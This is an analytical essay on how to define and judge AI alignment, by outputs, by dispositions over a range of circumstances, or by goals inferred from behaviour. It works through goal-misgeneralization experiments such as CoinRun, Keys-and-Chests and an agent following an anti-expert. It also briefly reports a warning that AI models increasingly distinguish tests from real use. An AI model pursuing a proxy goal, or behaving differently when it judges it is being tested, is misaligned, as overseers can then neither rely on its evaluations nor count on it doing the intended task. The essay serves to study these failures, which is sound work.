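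An agent that seeks the coin can also fail through bad luck. Suppose a second agent heads for the coin wherever it is, but in one level it mistimes a jump and dies a step short. Whether judged by reward or by task, this agent fails that episode, while the one that ran into a coin by accident passes.

### An agent that does nothing

An agent that stands still at the left end of every CoinRun level is impact aligned, because it never takes an action that anyone would judge bad. A network that outputs nothing and a program that crashes on startup are impact aligned for the same reason.

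In the sphere world, the agent that trained without a partner is close to this one. It learned to avoid the spheres, so it passes a test for harm but fails the task. The agent with the flipped view gets stuck and also avoids most penalties. Compared with a baseline of no agent, it does better than the same agent with a working view and an anti-expert to follow.

A defender of the harm standard can answer that it was never meant to measure usefulness. A harmless but useless agent is safe, and designers can ask for usefulness separately. This position is consistent, but it gives "aligned" a much weaker meaning than most people do. It also assumes that inaction is harmless, which is true in a game but often false elsewhere. Marklund and colleagues compare an agent with a world in which nobody deployed it, where people might still be doing the work themselves. If a machine replaces a nurse and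 then does nothing, patients are worse off than if it had never been deployed.

Another remedy draws on how a contributor to the forum thread separated alignment research from research on making AI more capable. The contributor considered work to be more about alignment if it leads to more desirable outcomes among those that are equally hard to achieve. One could adapt this to agents by comparing each result with the best that an agent of the same ability could have achieved. A CoinRun agent that can cross the level but stands still would then fail because it could have collected the coin, while a crashed program would not fail because it could not have done any better. This resolves the example but requires knowing what the agent can do, and outputs that show it only standing still provide no evidence of that.

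### Whether outcomes can show misalignment

Großmann argues that nobody can infer misalignment from outcomes alone, because an aligned system may cause harm by accident or through outside events, and a misaligned one may cause none. He compares the mistake to hindsight in negligence law, where courts should judge an action by what was knowable beforehand. His example is an AI system that invents the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2000. Judged by the intentions and knowledge of the time, the invention might well have been aligned. But if Transformers contributed to severe harm decades later, then under a definition based on consequences, the system could become misaligned after the fact.

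Part of this objection doesn't apply to the three games. Their designers fixed the target before the tests, and an episode ends within minutes, so there are no distant consequences to wait for. But the verdict can still depend on when one judges the outputs. In the invented level above, the efficient player has opened all five chests by step 100, while the player that gathers keys first has opened none. By step 200, both have opened all five.

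The point about accidents applies fully, as the lucky coin shows. But Großmann is objecting to inferring misalignment from results that are harmful or judged "unintended" in retrospect. He accepts a different sense of misalignment, in which behaviour deviates from a target someone specified in advance, whether or not it does harm. In that sense, the CoinRun agent was misaligned on the test levels, and so was the agent that followed the anti-expert, though he discusses neither.

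The reply to the objection is that people can check a system's outputs and are affected by them. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that researchers largely don't know what goals today's systems have. A definition based on hidden goals may therefore give no verdict on a system already in use. Hubinger's scheme also supports the reply, since it makes good objectives a means to good actions. In it, an agent that has the right objective and pursues it effectively will be impact aligned. The forum contributor who describes outcome alignment finds it closer to what we care about as a species, but calls the notion based on intentions cleaner.

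This is a good reason to care about outputs but a weaker reason to define alignment by them, because the same bad score can call for opposite repairs, and no one can tell from the score alone which is needed. The agent with the flipped view would score higher if it navigated better. The agent following the anti-expert already navigates well, and making it faster would only let it collect more penalties per episode. Jha and colleagues similarly argue that reducing language models' errors prevents harm from incompetence but can make a system with bad aims more dangerous.

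Outputs can also be checked only after the agent produces them. When training ended, the designers could have watched the finished CoinRun agent only on levels with the coin at the right-hand end. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* uses a separate word, "robustness", for continuing to behave as intended in unfamiliar conditions. In those terms, one could say that the agent was aligned but not robust. A designer deciding whether to use it somewhere new would need to know about both its alignment and its robustness.

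## Judging by dispositions

A designer choosing where to use an agent wants to know how it would behave there, which its past outputs may not reveal. Dispositional definitions count an agent as aligned if it would act as intended across a stated range of circumstances, just as a glass is fragile if it would break when dropped, even if no one ever drops it.

Let $S$ be the set of circumstances in the range, $w(s)$ the weight of circumstance $s$ (the weights add up to 1), and $p(s)$ the probability that the policy acts as intended in $s$. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of failures one is willing to tolerate. Relative to these choices, the agent is aligned if

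$$\sum_{s \in S} w(s)\,p(s) \ge 1-\varepsilon$$

This looks like the average for outputs, but $S$ can include levels that nobody will ever generate. For an agent with memory, each circumstance should be a whole episode that starts with blank memory. Otherwise the cultural-transmission agent would count as a different agent after every sphere it visits.

A dispositional verdict applies to the trained network, so it doesn't change when the agent leaves training. Judged by its outputs, the CoinRun agent was aligned in training and misaligned once the coin moved. The dispositional verdict depends instead on the range of situations considered. If that range includes many levels with moved coins, the agent was already misaligned at the end of training, before anyone had moved a coin. If it includes none, the agent is still aligned while it runs past a coin in the test. For a given range, only further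 training can change the verdict, because it alters the network.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition of this kind, defining misalignment as a propensity. The report also warns that AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. For such a model, a range made up only of tests would leave out its behaviour in real use, which matters most.

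The alignment researcher Rohin Shah, whose team repeated the coin experiment, favours the generalization-focused approach. It divides alignment into the problem of getting strong performance in normal situations and the problem of getting acceptable behaviour in all situations. A model's goals matter in this approach only because knowing them helps to predict what it will do.

Whether all three agents meet this low standard depends on what "acceptable" means. If it means "not catastrophic", they all pass, because they do well in training and nothing they could do in these games would be a catastrophe. If it means doing the job at least passably, the CoinRun agent and the cultural-transmission agent fail. These verdicts come from applying the wording literally. Shah and colleagues call the agents' behaviour goal misgeneralization and do not ask whether it is acceptable in this sense.

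### How the range decides the verdict

Suppose a CoinRun agent gets the coin in 95 per cent of ordinary levels and in 30 per cent of levels with a moved coin, and the pass mark is 90 per cent. (These numbers are invented.) If moved-coin levels make up a fraction $q$ of the range, the agent passes when

$$0.95(1-q) + 0.30q \ge 0.90, \quad \text{so} \quad q \le \frac{0.05}{0.65} \approx 0.077$$

The agent is therefore aligned if moved coins make up 7 per cent of the range and misaligned if they make up 8 per cent. Two people could agree on every measurement of this agent and still disagree about whether it is aligned, because one thinks moved coins are rare and the other thinks they are a normal part of the game.

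The limit also depends on the pass mark. At 95 per cent, the agent passes only if the range includes no moved coins, while at 60 per cent it could pass even if moved coins made up more than half of the range.

### What the coin-placement experiments found

Langosco and colleagues trained several agents, varying how often the coin was in a random place during training. When this happened in 2 per cent of the levels (2,000 of 100,000), the agents were much less likely to run past a moved coin, and higher percentages reduced the likelihood further. An agent that always ran right would have lost at most 2 per cent of its training reward, and less in practice, since it would have hit some of those coins by accident. That small loss was enough for training to produce a different policy.

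Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position separately in training and testing and measured the average reward for each combination. They picked a starting point along the level, placed the coin at random between there and the right-hand end in steps of 10 per cent of the level's length, and dropped it until it landed on something solid. Agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20 per cent of the level went on to collect them wherever they were, unlike agents that had only seen the coin at the end.

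The two remedies differ more than they seem to, because Langosco and colleagues made large changes to a few levels, while Shah and colleagues made small changes to about two thirds of the levels. The proportion is that high because, in steps of 10 per cent, the last fifth of a level has only three possible positions, and two of them are short of the end.

But a little variation isn't always enough. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, then enlarged the region where the cheese could be. With larger regions, the agents did better in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept using the corner as a proxy until the region was quite large.

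All of this is evidence about training methods. The agent trained with the coin placed randomly in 2 per cent of levels is a different network from the one trained without any such levels, so its good behaviour can't be credited to the original. Its behaviour does show that a network of this design can learn to go for the coin when training requires it.

### Does the agent respond to the coin at all?

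An agent can hit the coin by accident, so both teams compared its results with what happens when the coin is invisible. They came to slightly different conclusions.

Langosco and colleagues counted the episodes in which their agents missed the coin and reached the end of the level. Even agents that had never seen the coin moved missed it this way somewhat less often than a policy that ignored the coin would have. If the difference is due to the coin, these agents had a weak disposition to collect it, which their tendency to run right usually outweighed.

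The count could also be lower because some agents stalled or died near a misplaced coin without collecting it. An agent only counts as misgeneralizing if it reaches the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues checked for deaths and stalling, but only on levels with the coin in its usual place.

Shah and colleagues took agents trained with the coin at the end of the level and tested them with the coin made invisible. The agents earned nearly the same reward as when the coin was visible, and the researchers concluded that they collected coins only by bumping into them. Each average covered 10,000 episodes, so chance differences between episodes would shift the success rate by only about half a percentage point, although differences between training runs could add to this. Any disposition to seek the coin must have been very weak.

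The results don't have to conflict, because the agents were different. Shah and colleagues' agents had memory and trained on about a thousand times as many levels, and their coins always rested on solid ground. One kind of network could have a weak tendency towards coins while the other has none.

In a third comparison, reported in *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a standard agent on levels with the coin at the end and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. It got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them, while a simple program that kept moving right and jumped at random got it in 55.50 per cent. With so many levels, the difference of 3.63 percentage points is too large to be chance, but Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent may just be better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. The test can't rule that out, because it compares the agent with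 a different program instead of comparing the same agent's behaviour with and without the coin visible.

Their figures also show how much luck can contribute. In their version of the game, a program that knew nothing about coins could reach more than half of the moved coins. If the invented agent above got 59 per cent of moved coins instead of 30, it would pass until moved coins made up about 14 per cent of the range.

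Defining alignment by a share of successes has the same weakness as judging by outputs, because both give the agent credit for coins it hits by luck. A stricter definition could subtract the chance that the agent hits an invisible coin from the chance that it collects a visible one. For an agent that ignores coins, this difference is zero on every level, including the ordinary ones where it never misses. By this measure, Shah and colleagues' agents were never disposed to collect coins over any range of levels. The weak tendency that Langosco and colleagues may have found would give their agents a score slightly above zero, which is still far from what their designers wanted.

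### Aligned under every range

One way to avoid arguing about the range is to require good behaviour under all possible ranges. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show what this involves, using the idea of regret. An agent's regret in a level is the best average reward that any policy could get there minus the average reward that the agent gets:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

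Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $\theta$ the level and $V$ the expected discounted reward. Suppose an agent passes if its average regret over a range is at most $\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is now a shortfall in reward instead of a share of failures. If its regret in its worst level is at most $\varepsilon$, it passes under every range, because an average can't exceed its largest term. If its regret is greater than $\varepsilon$ in any level, it fails under the range that gives all the weight to that level. An agent is therefore aligned under every range exactly when its regret in its worst level is at most $\varepsilon$.

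This requires the policy to be able to observe everything about the level. In the sphere game the order is hidden, so a policy that isn't given the order can't match one that knows it from the start. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend their result to such cases by comparing the agent only with policies that have the same information, but the guarantee is weaker.

The result also suggests a way to train. In a fixed mix of levels, distinguishing ones may be too rare to affect what the agent learns, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a second program, an adversary, to look for levels where the agent's regret was high and train the agent on them. An agent that follows a proxy has high regret in distinguishing levels, so the adversary should find those levels and present them more often.

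They tested this in three small maze games, training agents either without distinguishing levels or with them as 0.001 to 10 per cent of the training mix. In one game the cheese was usually in the corner, and in another it was usually on a dish. The third was a version of Keys-and-Chests in which ordinary levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests.

For Keys-and-Chests, they suggest formalising the proxy as a reward of $1-\eta$ for each key collected and $\eta$ for each chest opened, with $\eta$ between 0 and 1. An agent pursuing this reward still aims to open chests, but it also collects keys for their own sake. If $\eta$ is one half and the agent collects every key and opens every chest it can, keys provide half of its proxy reward in an ordinary level (3 keys and 3 opened chests) and about 77 per cent in a distinguishing one (10 keys and 3 opened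 chests).

In this version the episode ends when the agent has opened as many chests as it can, so an agent that values keys has a reason to leave one chest shut until it has collected all the keys. Langosco and colleagues saw their own agent act in this order. However, a level with surplus keys doesn't help distinguish agents that value keys from agents that value chests if all the keys lie on the shortest route through the chests, because collecting them requires no detour.

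| Training method | Result |
|---|---|
| Fixed mix of levels | Misgeneralized until distinguishing levels reached about 10 per cent of the mix in the corner and key games, and about 1 per cent in the dish game |
| Adversary that estimates regret from past scores | More robust in the two cheese games, but in the key game the more flexible version did worse than the fixed mix |
| More flexible adversary that knows the best possible score | Robust in all three games at every percentage tested above zero |

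The result in the key game was poor because an adversary without access to the best possible score has to estimate it from the agent's highest score so far in each level. With only three chests in the maze, the agent seldom does well by chance, so the estimate is too low and the adversary misses levels where the agent could have done much better. When the training mix contained no distinguishing levels, the adversary could help only if it could create them by editing other levels.

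These thresholds also show that the 2 per cent figure, which was enough for CoinRun, is not a general rule. In the corner game, Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested trained agents on 122 copies of one maze that differed only in the cheese's position. Agents with better training found it in more of these positions. An agent can therefore be disposed to find the cheese in some positions but not others, and a single success rate does not show which.

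### An agent that learns during the test

Unlike the three agents, the CoinRun agent that Armstrong and colleagues built could go on learning during its test. They call it ACE, after its Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation, and it works as follows:

1. The agent trains on ordinary levels and records which images came with a reward and which did not.
2. It explores 50 levels with moved coins for 50 steps each, mostly moving right, and saves what it sees. It gets no information about rewards there.
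3. The algorithm compares the new images with the old ones and produces two guesses about what was rewarded, which turn out to be reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin.
4. A person looks at two images, one for each guess, and chooses the one that shows the real goal.
5. The agent practises in the new levels for 100,000 steps, using the chosen guess as its reward.

After this, ACE got the coin in 71.70 per cent of 50,000 moved-coin levels, compared with 59.13 per cent for the standard agent. A "prudent" version, which skipped the human choice and tried to satisfy both guesses, got the coin in 65.42 per cent. In a level where the standard agent jumped endlessly against the right-hand wall, ACE turned back to fetch the coin.

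Armstrong and colleagues claim in their paper's subtitle to have solved goal misgeneralization, which is too strong. The agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins, and would fail a pass mark of 90 per cent on these levels. They don't report how well an agent trained on moved coins with the real reward would do, so it is unclear how many misses were avoidable. Armstrong and colleagues tested the algorithm on one game, it is proprietary, and most of the evidence comes from the company that owns it.

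Still, ACE raises the question of whether a disposition to acquire the right disposition should count as alignment under a dispositional definition. At the end of its ordinary training, ACE was not yet disposed to collect moved coins, but it was disposed to become so. Similarly, an unmagnetized iron bar attracts no pins but would do so after someone stroked it with a magnet.

If behavior that an agent would learn only with further training always counts, the definition rules out almost nothing. The ordinary CoinRun network would probably learn to collect moved coins too with enough training on them, and nobody would call it aligned for that reason. Shah and colleagues handle this by separating capabilities from goals. They call a model capable of a task if a small amount of tuning would make it do the task well, but they treat the task as a candidate for the model's goal only if the model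 does it well without further tuning. By that standard, ACE was at most capable of collecting moved coins before it encountered any, and it acquired the goal later.

This seems right if one is judging the network. But one could also judge the whole system, including its learning algorithm, and include the period of adaptation in the range, so that the early failures count against it. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, so 100,000 steps of practice take at least 100 levels, on top of the 50 it explored. This period hardly matters over 50,000 levels of a game, but it would matter a great deal if the first failure did serious harm. The system would also have to include the person who chose between the images; otherwise, only the prudent version's results would count.

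The cultural-transmission agent's task was to learn within an episode, so the relevant disposition is to acquire the right behaviour. The agent has that disposition when its partner is reliable, but when the partner is an anti-expert, it learns the wrong order or just keeps following the partner.

### Masks, finks and mimics

Saying that an agent "would" do something is less simple than it looks. Philosophers used to explain dispositions with a plain conditional, so that a glass is fragile if it would break when dropped. They have since found three kinds of counterexample:

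- A mask prevents a disposition from showing. A glass packed in foam wouldn't break if dropped, but it is still fragile.
- A fink changes the disposition when someone tests it. In an example by the philosopher C. B. Martin, a device attached to a dead wire makes it live whenever a conductor touches it. The wire would carry current if touched, but until then it is dead.
- A mimic produces the same result without the disposition. An iron pot attached to a bomb that explodes on impact would break if dropped, but it is not fragile.

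ACE is like the wire, because putting it among moved coins starts the process that makes it collect them. David Lewis proposed handling finks by asking what the object would do if it kept its present internal structure throughout the test. If ACE's network had stayed as it was after ordinary training, nothing new would have made it turn back for a coin, so on Lewis's account it lacked the disposition to collect moved coins. The CoinRun and Keys-and-Chests agents do not raise this problem, because the tests did not alter their networks.

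On ordinary levels, the CoinRun agent looks like a mimic of a coin-seeker. It gets the coin because of where the designers put it. A defender of the agent could reply that it does have a disposition to seek coins, and that moving the coin masks it. Langosco and colleagues mention that an agent might fail to recognize the coin in an unfamiliar place, which is one way this masking could happen.

The usual way to check for a mask is to remove it, as one might take the glass out of its foam. In CoinRun, this means putting the coin back at the end, where the agent would get it whether it was seeking coins or running right, so the check can't distinguish the two. Hiding the coin is a better test. If the agent had been trying to get coins and something had interfered, a visible coin should have made at least some difference to its behavior, and Shah and colleagues found almost none. A total failure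 to recognize moved coins would explain this equally well, but an agent that can recognize a coin only at the right-hand end isn't disposed to seek coins in general. Langosco and colleagues found a small difference, which is more compatible with a masked disposition in their agents, although a weak one.

Surplus keys fit the idea of a mask better. The Keys-and-Chests agent learned to open chests and still opens them in the test, but it puts off the last one to fetch keys. With fewer keys in the maze, it opens chests more directly. The key icons that sometimes distracted it for the rest of an episode may also be a mask. But hiding them would be a poor test, because the agent has no other way to detect that it holds a key.

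This is an awkward case of masking because the interference comes partly from the agent itself. Foam is separate from the glass, but the pull towards spare keys is part of the same network as the tendency to open chests. Philosophers disagree about whether something inside an object can mask one of its own dispositions. If it can, the agent is disposed to open chests and also disposed to interfere with its own chest-opening. If it can't, the agent is disposed to open chests only when there are few spare keys. Both descriptions predict the same behaviour in every maze, so no further test could decide between them. The formula with $S$ and $w(s)$ avoids the question by counting what the agent does, regardless of why.

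Removing the suspected mask gives a clearer answer for the cultural-transmission agent. If a bad partner were masking a disposition to find the right order, the agent should find the order when alone. The limited evidence indicates that it seldom does. The bad partner therefore isn't suppressing much ability to work out the order, and a good partner supplies something the agent lacks. A bad partner may still mask a more modest disposition to remember a correct order once shown it. The agent can do this after a good partner leaves, but a bad partner never shows it a correct order to remember.

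### Which circumstances should count?

The main objection to dispositional definitions is that no range is privileged. Someone who wants an agent to pass can choose a range where it does well, and a critic can choose one where it does badly. The researchers did not apply such a definition, but their results lead to these verdicts:

| Range | CoinRun | Keys and chests | Cultural transmission |
|---|---|---|---|
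| Training conditions | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Test conditions | Fails | Depends on the standard and on an unreported failure rate | Fails |
| Every possible condition | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The dispositional definition is not much use if the range of situations covers only training conditions, since every well-trained agent is then aligned, or if it covers everything, since no agent is. With everything included, the cultural-transmission agent would fail because it can't cope with an upside-down view, even if it ignored every bad partner. Shah and colleagues mention the no-free-lunch theorem, a mathematical result that may make complete robustness impossible to guarantee.

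They also point out that many features of the world stay fixed during training without anyone thinking about them. In one of their experiments, the fixed feature was episode length. An agent had to collect apples while avoiding monsters, and could pick up shields that destroyed a monster on contact. In 25-step training episodes, there were nearly always monsters around, so shields were worth having. When the agent then played for 200 steps, it destroyed the monsters but went on collecting shields instead of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes didn't have this problem. Few people would have thought to include longer episodes among the circumstances an agent must handle.

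A natural reply is to judge the agent under the conditions its designers meant it to handle. This sets the range of conditions independently of the argument about the agent, and it excludes upside-down cameras unless somebody planned for them. It works only if the designers had a view about the condition in question. Langosco and colleagues trained another maze agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. They call this goal misgeneralization if the agent was meant to collect lines. Nothing in its training indicates whether it was meant to pursue the colour or the shape, so the agent has no fixed standard to meet until the designers decide.

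For CoinRun, the reply nearly settles the matter. The intended goal is to collect the coin wherever the agent can reach it, although one could argue that the game's original designers only meant agents to handle a coin in its normal place at the right-hand end. Langosco and colleagues kept the same reward when they moved the coin, which confirms that they understood the goal as collecting it wherever it is. With moved coins making up a substantial part of the range, the agent fails at any demanding pass mark.

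In Keys-and-Chests, the reply implies that the range should include both mazes with more keys and mazes with more chests, because opening chests is an equally sensible goal in either. The verdict still depends, as it did for outputs, on whether the designers care how soon the chests open. If they don't, only the episodes in which the agent chases icons count as failures. If the pass mark is 90 per cent, half the mazes in the range have surplus keys and the agent never fails in the others, it could chase icons in a fifth of the surplus-key mazes and still pass.

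The cultural-transmission agent is the most difficult case because its designers had several aims. They built it to learn from a reliable partner and to cope when the partner left, and under those conditions it passes. But they also tested it with partners that went wrong, and proposed a later agent that would copy selectively. This could mean either that they wanted this agent to resist bad partners and it fell short, or that they intended only its successor to do so. If, as Shah and colleagues hold, the agent should have stopped following, then the conditions for judging it include anti-experts, and even a few of them are enough to fail it. If it did as intended in 95 per cent of episodes with good partners and never with an anti-expert, it would miss a 90 per cent pass mark once anti-experts made up more than about 5 per cent of its partners.

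## Judging by the goal inferred from behaviour

Suppose one CoinRun agent always heads for the moved coin but dies before reaching it in half the levels, while another ignores the coin but reaches it by accident in half the levels. Their success rates are equal, so they are equally aligned under a dispositional definition that counts successes, but not under a motivational one, because only the first is pursuing the right goal.

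Applying such a definition requires knowing what goal, if any, an agent is pursuing. On one view, an agent has a goal if that goal best explains its behaviour. Nothing inside the network has to correspond to the goal, so an observer can identify it just by watching the agent play.

### The intentional stance

This view draws on the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In an autobiographical essay in Philosophy Now, he describes the intentional stance as the strategy of interpreting an object as an agent with beliefs, desires and rationality. For example, one can treat a thermostat as something that "wants" to keep a room at a certain temperature and updates its "belief" about how warm the room is. The alternative is the physical stance, which predicts an object's behaviour from its make-up and the laws of physics.

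*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses Dennett's examples to show when each stance works better. Newton's laws directly predict the parabolic path of a falling stone, while saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why the path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat the room if it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

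Their third case is the network that chooses moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network plays well even without looking ahead. A mechanical description of it would be a huge list of numbers, but the description "it wants to win at Go" is short. The CoinRun network also reacts to one picture at a time, so its lack of memory doesn't prevent it from having a goal in this sense.

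Dennett's *True Believers* contrasts two views of belief. For a realist, whether a person has a certain belief is an internal fact that observers can make educated guesses about, like whether the person has a virus. For an interpretationist, it is more like whether the person has style or talent. People can disagree about goals in the same way, and a realist about goals would want to look inside the network before giving a verdict.

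Dennett does not conclude that beliefs and desires are fictions. According to Protevi's (2016) lecture notes on the essay, its thesis is that an intentional system is one whose behaviour the stance predicts well. In a passage that Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* reproduces, Dennett writes that human affairs contain patterns strong enough to absorb physical disturbances, and that we describe these patterns in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. The CoinRun agent shows a modest pattern of this kind, since it reaches the right-hand end despite different obstacles in every level.

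### Recovering a goal from choices

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would make a given behaviour a good choice, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and finds behaviour that earns a high reward.

An invented Keys-and-Chests level shows how this works. The agent holds a key and stands next to the last chest, and opening it ends the level. It can open the chest now, or first fetch a spare key, which it would reach in 50 steps, and open the chest at step 100. Let the chest be worth 1 and the spare key $k$, with a discount of 0.999 per step. Fetching the key first is better if

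$$0.999^{50}k + 0.999^{100} > 1, \quad \text{so} \quad k > 0.10$$

An agent that makes the detour is therefore acting as if a spare key were worth more than a tenth of a chest. This one choice can't show how much more, since it fits a value of 0.2 as well as 5. Watching the agent accept or refuse longer detours would narrow the range, but some uncertainty would always remain. *Behavioral Inference at Scale* cites a proof by Ng and Russell that infinitely many reward functions can lead to the same optimal behaviour.

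*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines a system's behavioural objective as the objective its behaviour appears to optimize. More formally, it is the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. "Perfect" is an idealization; one can picture an observer with unlimited data on what the system does.

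Hubinger later used this idea to define intent alignment. An agent is intent aligned if the optimal policy for its behavioural objective is impact aligned, meaning that it does nothing we would judge bad or dangerous. The optimal policy is what the agent would do if it never made mistakes, so a clumsy coin-seeker is judged as if it were a skilful one. Paul Christiano uses "intent aligned" for a different notion, which concerns what a system is trying to do.

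Hubinger did not apply his definition to the three agents. Taken literally, it makes all of them intent aligned, because an agent that perfectly ran right, collected keys or followed others would harm nobody in these games. They seem to share a failure he calls a lack of objective robustness, in which the behavioural objective does not match the reward used to train the agent.

By that standard, the CoinRun agent fails because an agent that runs right perfectly still misses coins. The Cultural-Transmission agent also fails, because following an anti-expert perfectly earns repeated penalties. The verdict on the Keys-and-Chests agent depends on how its behavioural objective weights keys and chests. If both count, an agent that pursues the objective perfectly could still open every chest, only later than necessary. If only keys counted, the agent would have no reason to open chests, but the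 real agent does open them.

### Agents and devices

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that there is a goal to find. Orseau and colleagues devised a test for whether a description in terms of goals is better than a plain list of reactions. They call a system an agent if the goals describe it better and a device if the reactions do. The test has four steps:

1. List the possible devices. Each is a rule that gives the probability of every action, based on what the system has observed and done so far. Work out how probable the observed actions are under each rule, and average the results, giving each rule a prior weight. This average is the device mixture, $p_{\text{dev}}$.
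2. List the possible goals. For each one, work out the best actions, and assume that the system takes a best action with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and some other action with probability $\varepsilon$. Average over every $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 1, and then over the goals, again with prior weights. This is the agent mixture, $p_{\text{agt}}$.
3. Compare the two. If agents and devices are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the system is an agent, given its trajectory $\tau$ (the record of what it observed and did), is
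$$P(\text{agent} \mid \tau) = \frac{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) + p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)}$$
4. Work out which goal fits best. The probability of each goal is proportional to its prior weight times the probability of the trajectory under that goal. The result is the posterior distribution over goals.

Because step 2 allows for errors, an agent can have a goal and still pursue it imperfectly.

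Orseau and colleagues try the test in a small grid with four coloured balloons as the possible goals. Their devices react only to the kind of cell in front of them and their own last move. Suppose an object is already moving right, with the red balloon ahead of it and the other balloons behind it. It takes ten more steps and reaches the red balloon. If its goal is the red balloon, the probability of these steps, averaged over $\varepsilon$, is 1/11. The red balloon has a prior weight of 1/4, so it contributes 1/44, and the other goals add almost nothing.

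Under the device hypothesis, the object faces an empty cell for nine steps and the balloon for the last one. Averaged over all the rules it could be following, its moves have probability 1/880. The path is therefore 20 times as probable under the agent mixture as under the device hypothesis, and the probability that the object is an agent is 20/21, or about 0.95.

Langosco and colleagues use this test in their formal definition of goal misgeneralization, with reward functions as the goals. A policy misgeneralizes if its test reward is low and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average over its test trajectories. It acts as if it had a goal, but achieving that goal doesn't earn the reward.

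The definition was checked in a 20-by-20 grid, using paths constructed to imitate four kinds of policy rather than a trained network. Each path started from a random square.

| Kind of policy | How the researchers made the path | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Working as in training | Shortest path to the goal in its usual place | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | Shortest path to the usual place, with the goal now elsewhere | 0.9999 |
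| Capability failure | Random steps, unless the path met a memorized route, which it then followed to the end | 0.0674 |
| Robust | Shortest path to the goal wherever it was | 0.9999 |

The test separates goal misgeneralization from capability failure, as the researchers hoped, but not from robust behaviour, which is also goal-directed. The definition relies on low reward to make that second distinction. These are also easy cases, because a shortest path to a square is close to ideal evidence for the goal of reaching it, and random steps are close to ideal evidence against any goal.

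Langosco and colleagues did not run the calculation on their CoinRun or Keys-and-Chests agents. They acknowledge that choosing a useful prior over goals is hard and that the computation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

CoinRun might be more borderline than the grid suggests, because "keep moving right and jump" is a short description of the agent as a device. In the experiment by Armstrong and colleagues, a program that did little more than this reached over half of the moved coins. The trained agent also avoids enemies and gets past varied obstacles, which is easier to describe as trying to reach the end alive than as a list of reactions. It probably counts as an agent, but it is closer to the thermostat than AlphaGo's network is.

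### Coin or right-hand end?

Once an observer accepts that the CoinRun agent has some goal, the last step of the test is to calculate the probability of each candidate goal with Bayes' rule. Suppose the only candidates are "coin" and "right", each with a prior probability of 0.5. On an ordinary level, an agent with either goal would make the same run to the coin at the end, so watching the agent on all 100,000 training levels leaves both probabilities at 0.5.

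Now the coin moves. Suppose a coin-seeker skips a moved coin and runs to the end 5 per cent of the time, because it sometimes misjudges a jump, while a right-mover does so 80 per cent of the time. (These numbers are invented.) After a single skip, the probability of "right" is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.80}{0.5 \times 0.80 + 0.5 \times 0.05} \approx 0.94$$

A collected coin is weaker evidence that the agent's goal is to get the coin, because an agent that only moves right hits 20 per cent of moved coins by accident. A success rate counts every collected coin equally, whereas this calculation gives a collected coin less weight the more often such accidents would happen.

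The result also depends on the prior. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a forum post that discusses the CoinRun agent, suggests that training favours simpler goals, such as "go to the end of the level" over "pick up the coin and go to the end". The reasoning is that a simpler goal fixes fewer of the network's parameters, so more parameter settings produce it and training is more likely to find one. The post doesn't test this guess. The table shows how much a preference for simpler goals could matter.

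| Prior probability of "right" | After the training levels | After one skip | After one skip and two collected coins | After three skips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.998 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.9998 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.993 | 0.86 | 0.99997 |

Before the test, the observer's opinion about the agent's goal is just the prior. After three skips in a row, the prior hardly matters.

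The calculation compares only the goals on the list. If the list also included "move to the wall", a skipped coin would support that goal as much as "right", and the observer would need a different experiment to tell the two apart. Langosco and colleagues carried out such an experiment.

Starace and Soule's results show how well motives and beliefs can be inferred from behaviour when the possible answers are a fixed list. They had a language model play 36 characters in grid worlds, each with one of four motives, such as wealth or safety, and one of nine belief systems, such as "lawful good". Programs trained on the characters' behaviour identified the motive 98 to 100 per cent of the time. They identified the belief system at most 34 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent by chance, partly because the same act can have several explanations. For example, a character might help someone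 out of altruism or because it expects a favour in return.

This is encouraging for an observer choosing between "coin" and "right", but less so for one who doesn't know which goals to consider. The researchers assigned the motives and told the programs which four to choose from. Nobody assigned the CoinRun agent the goal "move right", so an observer had to think of that goal before they could choose it.

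### Training goals, test goals and capability

Shah and colleagues draw on the intentional stance but define goals in terms of tasks instead of reward functions. They count a model's behaviour in a setting as consistent with a goal if the model performs the corresponding task well there without further tuning. Training goals are those consistent with the model's behaviour in training, and test goals are those consistent with its behaviour in the test. A model can have several of each. "Collect the coin" and "reach the end" are both training goals of the CoinRun agent, but only "reach the end" is a test goal.

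The Bayesian calculation leaves open whether the agent was already pursuing the wrong goal before the coin moved. On Shah and colleagues' view, its behaviour in training was consistent with both goals, and there need not be a further fact about which one it had.

Under their definition, a model's goal has misgeneralized if all of the following hold in the test setting:

- The model is capable of the intended task.
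- Its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal.
- Its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

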